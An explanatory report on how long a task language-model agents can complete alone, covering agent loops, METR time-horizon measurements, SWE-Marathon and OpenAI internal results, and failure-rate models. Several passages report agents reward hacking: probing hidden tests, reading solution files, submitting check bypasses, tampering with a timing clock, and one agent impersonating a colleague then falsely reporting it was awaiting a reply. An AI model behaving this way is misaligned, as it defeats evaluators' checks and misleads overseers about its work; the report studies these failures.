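# Long-horizon autonomous task completion in language-model agents: where it comes from and how fast it can be replicated

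## What does it mean for an AI agent to finish a long task on its own?

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It calls tools, such as a command line or a web browser, reads what they return and picks its next action. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new question after each answer, an agent can keep working for hours, and by 2026 the best ones could finish some jobs that would take a skilled programmer weeks. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which models try to rebuild existing programs without access to the source code, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines.

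Results like this raise two questions. The first is whether the ability comes from the model, the software around it, or the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. The second is how soon other developers, including those who let anyone download their models, can reproduce the ability once one company's agents have it.

"On its own" here means only that the agent works without help between the start and end of a run. A person still picks the goal, grants access to files and tools, and often writes a long specification. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) describes leaving OpenAI's coding agent Codex to build a design tool from an empty folder. Codex ran for about 25 hours without interruption, but it worked from a written specification that included rules for when to run checks and what counted as finished.

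### The agent loop

Suppose a subscription company finds that some of its invoices show the wrong total. It gives an agent access to its billing program, which consists of a few hundred files the agent has never read, and asks the agent to find and fix the fault.

The software around the model, which developers call the scaffold or harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the working folder and the company's request. The model receives this prompt as tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens come to about 500 pages.

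*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex. The model generates either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running the billing program's tests. The model cannot run anything itself, so the scaffold runs the tests, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. If a test has failed, the model might then request the relevant file, which the scaffold also appends. This continues until the model produces a message with no tool call, which ends the loop.

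Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), which describes the Chinese developer's research agent, expresses the same loop in symbols. At step t, the model receives a state sₜ and produces a thought and an action. If the action is a tool call, a context manager builds the next state, sₜ₊₁, from sₜ, the thought and the tool's result. If the action is "finish", the run ends.

In the invented case, the agent finds that a date function drops the last day of each month. It corrects the function and reruns the tests, but a different test fails because the discount module had been adding a day to make up for the missing one. The agent removes the extra day. Old invoices then come out wrong because the program stored them under the old count. Each new fault makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous repair.

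The agent can use information from earlier steps only because those steps are still in the prompt. Codex resends the full history with every call, so the total text the model processes grows much faster than the conversation itself. If the first prompt has 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the conversation holds 405,000 tokens after 200 steps, but the 200 calls together have sent the model about 41 million. Developers avoid most of the repeated computation by caching the part of the prompt that has not changed. With caching, as Bolin explains, the computation needed to run the model grows in proportion to the conversation's length rather than to its square.

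Caching saves money, but cached tokens still take up space in the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can take into account in one call. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and lists what fills it: instructions, tool descriptions, tool results, and the model's own reasoning and output. Many of the company's recent models have a window of a million tokens. The billing run's 405,000 tokens would fit into that, but would overflow the 200,000-token window of some older Claude models well before step 200. In June 2025 Moonshot AI reported that a research agent with no memory management could easily overflow its window within ten iterations, and that Moonshot's own agent got past fifty by discarding documents it no longer needed.

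Codex handles the limit by compaction. When the conversation passes a certain size, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version that leaves some things out, and the agent continues from there. If that version omits why the agent removed the extra day from the discount module, the agent may later mistake the odd-looking discount code for a new fault and put the day back.

### Three measures of length

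The length of a task can mean how long a human expert would need, how long the agent runs, or how many steps and tokens it uses. The three can differ by orders of magnitude.

Task length is usually measured by how long a task takes a human. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, pays professionals to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses these times to calculate an agent's "50% time horizon", the task length at which it predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. METR (2026) explains that the horizon measures how much serial human labour an agent can replace. It doesn't directly measure how long an agent can work unattended, though the name may suggest that. The horizon also depends on whose time is measured. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises thinking of a new hire or a freelancer with little background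 in the job. The engineer who wrote the billing program might find the date fault in ten minutes, while a newcomer might need a morning.

Agents usually finish faster than people on the tasks they complete, typically several times faster by METR's account. They look fewer things up, and they often write in one go what a person would write in stages. The bioinformatics toolkit shows how wide the gap can be. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for it; Opus 4.7 took 14 hours, at a cost of $251. With a 40-hour week, that makes the agent somewhere between six and fifty times as fast. The spread comes entirely from the guess about the human. (The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, and the model may have seen the original program in training, though Epoch AI found that memorisation did not dominate its results overall.)

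A long running time is not an achievement in itself. Another Epoch AI run lasted 19 days without human intervention, but its length reflects the budget as much as the agent's skill. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

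Step and token counts have the same weakness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it requires. But after a run, one can count only the actions the agent took. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a high count may just reflect a bad run. Token totals are even less reliable, since they depend on whether one counts resent text. The 25-hour Codex run used about 13 million tokens and produced about 30,000 lines of code, and neither figure converts into human hours.

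Chen and colleagues also distinguish the length of a task from the size of the model's context window and from whether a system keeps information between sessions, two properties that people often confuse with task length. A scaffold that summarises well can let a model with a short window complete a long task, while a model with a very large window may still start each session with no information from earlier ones.

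The time a person would need is a good measure of a task's length only if the work can't be divided into independent parts. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would take a person a thousand hours, but METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could do them side by side. The billing job couldn't be divided that way, because the agent couldn't see the second fault until it had repaired the first.

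It is less clear whether very long projects resemble the billing job or the stack of problems. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an early 2026 essay whose author works at METR, argues that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. It would be absurd to split an hour of debugging among several people, but a team can divide a month-long project, and projects that take many person-years are always divided. If this pattern holds for even the longest projects, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work. The essay expresses doubt that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. It also reports a METR colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by the calendar time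 a large team would need. This "team time" has been about the same as "solo time" for tasks of up to about 20 hours, but the two could diverge quickly for longer tasks.

### What a long task demands

Someone who understands dates, discounts and databases knows enough to make any one of the billing repairs, but finishing the whole job takes other abilities.

The agent has to plan by breaking the goal into pieces that it can complete and check, in an order that works, and it has to revise the plan when it turns out to be wrong. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (2026) argues that agents fail less because of the number of steps than because they discover that a prerequisite is missing or that an earlier breakdown of the task no longer holds. It proposes that the agent keep an explicit stack of goals. If the agent found that old invoices needed converting before a test could pass, it would put "convert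 the old invoices" on top of the stack, work on that, remove it and return to the goal beneath. If the goal itself proved mistaken, the agent would go back to the one it came from. Removing either the checking or the diagnosis of failures made results worse, in several settings worse than those of a plain agent loop.

The agent has to keep track of where things stand. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines this "task state" as the requirements to satisfy, the actions already done, the files or other products that exist, and the facts discovered on the way. Some of it survives outside the model. The repaired date function stays in the code base whatever happens to the prompt, but the reason for the repair is saved only if the agent writes it down. This is why Choi had Codex keep its plan, decisions and progress in files that it could reread.

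An agent is also bound to make errors of its own over hundreds of steps. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of them, the record contained enough evidence to catch the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and most of them were attempts to answer research questions, so the percentages may not carry over to a coding agent of late 2026.

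Checking the result is separate from noticing errors along the way, since a run can go smoothly and deliver the wrong thing. In the 25-hour build, Codex had instructions to run tests and other automatic checks after each milestone and to fix any failure before going on. Such checks catch only the problems they test for. The billing program's tests could all pass while customers in one country received wrong invoices, if no test covered that country.

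The agent must also know when to stop. The basic loop ends whenever the model sends a message without a tool call, whether or not the work is complete. An agent could fix the date function, see the original test pass and report success while two faults remain. Chen and colleagues list declaring a half-finished job done as a typical failure of agents on long tasks, and *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes both premature stopping and endless repetition.

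### How developers train the models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) outlines the stages in which a model acquires its abilities. In pre-training, developers give the model a very large body of text and other data, and it learns patterns by predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge and can continue a half-written function, but it has had little practice at carrying out requests.

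Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen examples. For an agent, a good example is a whole trajectory, the record of one attempt with its reasoning, tool calls and results. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports fine-tuning the Chinese model GLM-4.6 on just 239 trajectories, which averaged 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls. They came from chains of up to five real code changes, each building on the one before, much like the billing repairs.

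In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without an example to copy, something scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check. For the billing job, the developer could let the model try dozens of times and score each try by running the tests. Algorithms differ in how they divide credit for one final score among hundreds of steps. Bengio and colleagues judge that earlier gains came largely from bigger models and bigger initial training runs, but that between January 2025 and early 2026 improvements came increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used.

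Distillation shortens post-training by training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This matters for reproduction because the teacher may belong to someone else.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Customers send requests to servers run by the developer or a partner, and some developers also let customers fine-tune a model there. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights and cannot recall them afterward. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, run it on their own machines and train it further.

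People often call open-weight models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues object to the label. Most developers of these models withhold the training data and code, and some attach restrictive licences. A fully open release includes weights, data and code, with no restrictions on use. The distinction matters in practice for long tasks. A company could run its billing agent on an open-weight model and retrain the model on its own code, but it couldn't inspect the practice tasks from which the model learned to persist through three faults in a row.

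Outsiders can see less of what a closed model does. They can record the actions it takes through their own tools, but they may not get its full reasoning. In Bolin's example, OpenAI's servers return the reasoning to Codex as a short summary and an encrypted block.

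## How long are the tasks that current agents can finish?

Outsiders can test a closed model by giving it tasks and counting how many it finishes, even though they can't see how it was trained. The length of task that agents can finish depends heavily on where the tasks come from. In February 2026, METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on self-contained programming problems and found that it succeeded about half the time at tasks that would take an expert 12 hours. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents, running on newer models, finished slightly under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its own researchers gave them.

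### How METR calculates a time horizon

The 12-hour figure is a 50% time horizon. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), after finding that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

METR draws its tasks from two larger collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and from a set of shorter problems. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has clear success criteria that a program can check.

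METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt its tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that one slow attempt doesn't dominate the result. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks without reliable human attempts, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

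Next, METR picks a scaffold for the model and adjusts it on a small development set, so that the model doesn't fail for a trivial reason such as a badly configured tool. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate test set, about a thousand runs in total, with a limit on tokens and time. With restarts and repairs, the whole process takes at least a week or two.

Some of the successes may be false. An agent asked to speed up a program could tamper with the clock that times it. This would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task. METR looks for reward hacking with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary.

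The last step turns all these passes and failures into one number. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log₂(H/t)))

P is the probability of success on a task that takes a human time t, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and P is one half, whatever the value of b.

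Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, and these two points determine b. Twelve hours is about 10.3 times as long as 1 hour 10 minutes, and log₂(10.3) is about 3.36. For P to be 0.8, b times 3.36 has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39, so b is about 0.41. For a four-hour task, H/t is 3 and log₂(3) is about 1.58. This gives P = 1/(1 + exp(−0.65)), or about 66%. The same curve gives the following predictions for other lengths:

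| Time a human expert needs | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 31% |
| 200 hours | 16% |

The curve is shallow, with each doubling of task length reducing the odds of success by only about a third. An agent can therefore occasionally finish a task far longer than its 50% horizon, but a user who needs four successes out of five has to stick to tasks about a tenth as long as that horizon. Taken literally, the formula puts the 99% horizon of Opus 4.6 at 18 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

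A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

### The measurements from 2025 to November 2026

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models at the time, had a horizon of just under an hour.

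By the end of that year, the task suite had few tasks left that the leading models couldn't do. Most of the tasks used in the original calculation had taken contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, easy to reward-hack or wrongly scored. The table shows how the estimates changed, in minutes, with confidence intervals in parentheses.

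| Model | Original suite | Revised suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The estimates for the oldest models went down and those for newer ones went up, so progress looked faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. METR also switched evaluation software at the same time, but this made little difference. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the measured speed of progress depends partly on which tasks are in the suite.

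Only five of the 31 longest tasks in the revised suite had times from human attempts, and the other 26 relied on estimates.

METR's first published figure for Opus 4.6, in February, was about 14.5 hours. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves, and the figure dropped to about 12 hours, though the agent's results hadn't changed. When a model fails few of the available tasks, there is little data to show where its curve crosses 50%, so a small change in the fitting can move the estimate by hours. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer foxphilip wrote that spring, described even the corrected figure as probably noisy.

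On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In March, Planned Obsolescence had guessed that agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours on software tasks like METR's by the end of the year, but doubted that METR could create new tasks fast enough to measure it. Part of the difficulty is getting human baselines, because one person needs five working weeks to attempt a single 200-hour task.

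METR published its longer tasks on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used tasks of up to 200 hours and estimates a doubling time of 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, or about 52-fold and 5.5-fold at the two ends of the interval.

That interval, about 64 to 149 days, excludes the original seven months, so the recent pace is faster than the average from 2019 to 2025. But it includes both of the January estimates from the revised suite, so we can't tell from it whether the pace has changed since January.

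### Work that needs judgement

A program can check whether code passes its tests, which makes coding easy to measure. It also makes coding easy to practise, because developers can use the same kind of check to score attempts in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check.

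Kinniment and colleagues therefore also tried tasks that come up in AI research but give an agent no quick sign of whether it is doing well. In one, models had to design a new way of evaluating AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

The designs have improved somewhat. METR rated designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were clearly below it. Apparently, METR's staff may not want to use a design even if it reaches that bar.

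How fast this kind of ability is growing is hard to say, because an expert has to read and assess every attempt, and experts can disagree. Matt Putz, who worked on the METR update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The doubling time of 3.6 months is therefore a poor guide to how soon an agent could, for example, choose a good research direction.

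### Projects of 40 to 400 hours

Agents usually fail at the longest projects, even when a program can check the result. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) put together 20 tasks that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. The tasks include writing a C compiler, building a working copy of the chat service Slack, and porting Kubernetes, a large system for managing software across many computers, to another programming language.

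For most tasks, the agent can run some visible tests while it works, but success depends on a stricter hidden set. The hidden checks for the Kubernetes port include about 3,600 tests. For four of the product copies, another AI agent also operates the finished interface as a user would, and the lower of the two scores counts.

The researchers tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on each task, for 1,300 attempts in total. An attempt used 27.2 million tokens on average, but the median was 7.6 million because a few attempts used far more. The largest used 877 million. The models wrote only about 0.5% of all these tokens. Most of the rest was earlier material that the scaffold resent with each call.

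In June 2026 no combination solved more than 30% of its attempts, although the models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A score below 30% is roughly what METR's measurements would suggest for a model with a 12-hour horizon, since the curve for the older Opus 4.6 predicts 33% success on a 40-hour task and 11% on a 400-hour task. Newer models should have done better than that if the two sets of tasks were equally hard for their length.

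There are reasons to think they weren't. The expert times in SWE-Marathon are estimates, and an agent gets no credit for a nearly finished project. The agents also had only 2 to 10 hours for each task, and nobody told them the limit. Of the 526 failures the researchers analysed, 31% were timeouts. The Claude run that rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit for Epoch AI took 14 hours, longer than any SWE-Marathon task allowed.

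The benchmark also shows how much a long-task score can depend on protection against cheating. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent did something that looked like reward hacking, such as probing the hidden checks or reading a file that contained the solution. In 10.2%, or 132 attempts, it submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the checks. The defences caught all 132, and none passed. If all of them had passed, the average success rate would have been ten percentage points higher, a large increase when the best score is under 30%.

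GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, but Claude Opus 4.7 in only 0.5%. Desai and colleagues treat their overall rates as lower bounds because they could find only exploits that left a trace.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on how its agents handle the tasks people give them at work. Unlike benchmark tasks, these are not chosen because they can be specified and scored.

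In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported how often agents succeeded at research tasks. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

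The two reports could both be true under METR's formula, even though an intern that handles jobs of a few days should find three hours easy. Suppose that success inside OpenAI falls with task length as gradually as it does for Opus 4.6, with b at 0.41, and take 2.8 hours as the middle of the two-to-four-hour range. A 46% success rate then corresponds to a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On the same curve, an agent would still finish about one in five tasks that take three working days. OpenAI could then truthfully report that its agents do such tasks, even though a researcher who delegated one would usually see it fail.

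### Do benchmarks exaggerate?

A horizon of about two hours is far below what benchmarks imply for late 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that this gap discredits forecasts based on those benchmarks.

Naam compares 80% horizons from internal work at OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons that other analysts derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For the same models, the index-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the index-based horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

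Naam finds similar gaps (111-fold and 114-fold) for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon surpasses human researchers. Naam thinks this is because benchmarks favour clear-cut problems, since a machine has to mark the answers, while real work is messy. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

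The basic observation is sound, and OpenAI also finds that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. But 26.7 hours is an extrapolation that METR never measured, and METR's own account of its method allows for a large gap. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and a factor of 133 is about two. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Similarly, in the November results on designing evaluations, agents were weak where checking the work took a lot of resources.

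These limits don't invalidate Naam's criticism. OpenAI's tasks mostly concern machine learning and software, which METR's suite also covers, so the gap can't come from comparing unrelated fields. Anyone who used the chart to predict how much of an AI researcher's work an agent could take over would have been badly wrong.

Part of the gap may come from how familiar the people used for comparison are with the code. METR times people who have never seen it. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect what its own researchers would need, one of its three-hour tasks might take a METR contractor a day or more. A fivefold difference in completion time would reduce the ratio of 33 to less than 7.

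The ratios also make the difference in success rates seem larger than it is. The curve is so shallow that a moderate change in success rate corresponds to a huge change in task length. With b at 0.41, an agent with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours should complete about 94% of two-to-four-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46%, which is a serious shortfall, but one better described as half the expected success rate than as a 133-fold difference.

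Naam's addendum takes up another objection, that some of the tasks people give to agents may be impossible. A benchmark can leave out tasks that nobody has solved, but a researcher may ask for a bug fix when the fault lies elsewhere, or for an improvement that doesn't exist. Impossible tasks would lower an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. If 15% of the tasks had no solution, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the same curve, that would shorten the 80% horizon about tenfold, while the 50% horizon would shrink by less than half. A comparison at 50% would therefore be fairer, though the 15% is only an illustration.

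Naam's claim about slow growth is weaker at the 50% level. A rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length implies that the 50% horizon grew nearly sixfold between March and October, from about 22 minutes to a little over two hours. That is one doubling every 2.7 months, slightly faster than METR's central estimate of 3.6. This result depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If it fell twice as steeply at OpenAI, the doubling time would be about 5.5 months, which is slower than METR's interval allows. The mix of tasks may also have changed as researchers learned what to delegate. Still, OpenAI's figures give little reason to think that progress is much slower on real research tasks than on benchmarks, even though it started from a far lower level.

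## Why do agents fail more often as tasks get longer?

A longer task has more steps, and each step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then finishes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. With 99% reliability per step, it finishes 37% of 100-step tasks, and with 99.9% it finishes 90%.

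Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find the longest task an agent can finish at a chosen success rate s. The answer is ln(s)/ln(p) steps:

| Success per step | Steps at 50% overall success | Steps at 80% overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

From the 99% row down, each row has a tenth of the errors of the row above and allows tasks ten times as long. On a test of single steps, improving from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point and would look like stagnation. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can finish, so scores on short tests can level off while task length keeps growing exponentially.

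### A constant failure rate

Because steps are hard to count in real programming tasks, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures length in human time instead. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. The probability of success on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

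where H is the agent's 50% time horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail, calls the failure rate at each moment the hazard, so this is a constant-hazard model.

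The model uses the 50% horizon to predict the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. In early 2025 the prediction held up fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord's curve also seemed to fit METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter.

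It does much worse for Claude Opus 4.6. With a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, the model should have an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours. METR's figure is about 1 hour 10 minutes. The table compares Ord's formula with the curve METR fitted:

| Time a human expert needs | Constant failure rate | METR's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 66% |
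| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 40% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 31% |

Opus 4.6 does worse than predicted on short tasks and better on long ones, although the last row is an extrapolation because METR's suite has no tasks over 30 hours. Other models show the same pattern. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter.

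### Why success falls more gradually than predicted

An agent may become less likely to fail the further it gets, perhaps because the riskiest part is over once it has understood the task and got its tools working. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting a Weibull curve to METR's data, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ), where λ sets the overall time scale and κ sets how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1.

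Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, compared with about 0.37 for people. This result persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A κ of 0.6 would put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 1.8 hours, and a κ of 0.49 would match METR's figure.

But the same curve can appear when no task has a falling failure rate, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, with a half-life of 48 hours on 60% of tasks and 75 minutes on the other 40%. It then succeeds at 98% of the easier 70-minute tasks and 52% of the harder ones, or 80% overall. At 12 hours it succeeds at 84% of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones, or 50% overall. These match the 80% and 50% horizons METR reported for Opus 4.6. The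 failure rate only seems to fall because the harder tasks produce most of the early failures.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Hamilton also warned that the data can't separate a task's length from its difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that if the 80% horizon on a curve like METR's is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, some mixture of constant failure rates will reproduce the curve perfectly. For Opus 4.6 the ratio is about a tenth. METR also found that GPT-5's results split between tasks it always solved and tasks it never solved, which is direct evidence that difficulty varies a lot.

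Part of the gap comes from how METR fits its curve. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. With a constant failure rate, a 50% horizon of 9 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so most of the gap disappears.

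The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of its experts' guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. Some tasks listed as long are actually short, and vice versa, which also makes success appear to fall more gradually with task length than it does. A rough correction would cut the 50% horizon by around 30% and raise the 80% horizon by around 20%, but METR considers both numbers very uncertain.

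Repeated attempts at the same task can separate differences in difficulty between tasks from a failure rate that changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, an agent should succeed in both of two attempts at a four-hour task as often as it succeeds in one attempt at an eight-hour task, even if some tasks are harder than others. If the rate falls during a task, two successes at the four-hour task should be rarer than one at the eight-hour task.

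Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no convincing case of a falling failure rate. For the median model in the revised suite, succeeding twice at a task was about as likely as succeeding once at a task 1.6 times as long. With a constant rate this factor would be two, so the lower figure suggests a rising rate. However, the result depends on which tasks are included. Among tasks whose lengths were estimates, the factor was almost exactly two.

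The test also assumes that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty, and that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task, but these assumptions may not hold. Still, differences in difficulty seem to explain the gradual decline better than agents becoming more reliable as they go, since METR has observed such differences and Zhao's test showed no sign of a falling failure rate.

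### Catching mistakes

A real agent can fix some of its mistakes, for instance after a failed test, whereas in the pⁿ model any mistake makes the whole task fail.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but catches and fixes half of its mistakes before they do harm. Harmful mistakes then occur on 0.5% of steps, and the agent finishes 61% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if it caught none. If it catches 90% of its mistakes, it finishes 90% of those tasks, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and catches none. In general, catching a share c of mistakes multiplies the 50% horizon by 1/(1 − c).

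The agent makes about one mistake per 100 steps, so if each repair takes ten steps, repairs lengthen the task to about 110 steps and lower the success rate by only about one percentage point. False alarms do more harm, and an agent that can't tell good work from bad may gain little from checking. If the agent also mistakes correct work for an error on one step in 200, and breaks it while trying to fix it, its rate of harmful mistakes rises from 0.1% to 0.6% and it finishes only 55% of the tasks.

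Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck a running total at every turn. Google's Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checking filled their context windows sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with reasoning switched on, hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

The example also casts doubt on Ord's inference that the good fit of a constant failure rate suggests agents recover poorly from mistakes. An agent that promptly repairs a fixed share of its mistakes still has a constant failure rate, only a lower one, so we can't tell from the shape of its success curve whether it recovers well.

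People may recover from mistakes better than agents do. In METR's data, they succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% instead of 0.4%, apparently because it counts each doubling of length as a single half-life.) Here too, the cause could be a mixture, since the human results combine people of different skill, and the more skilled ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

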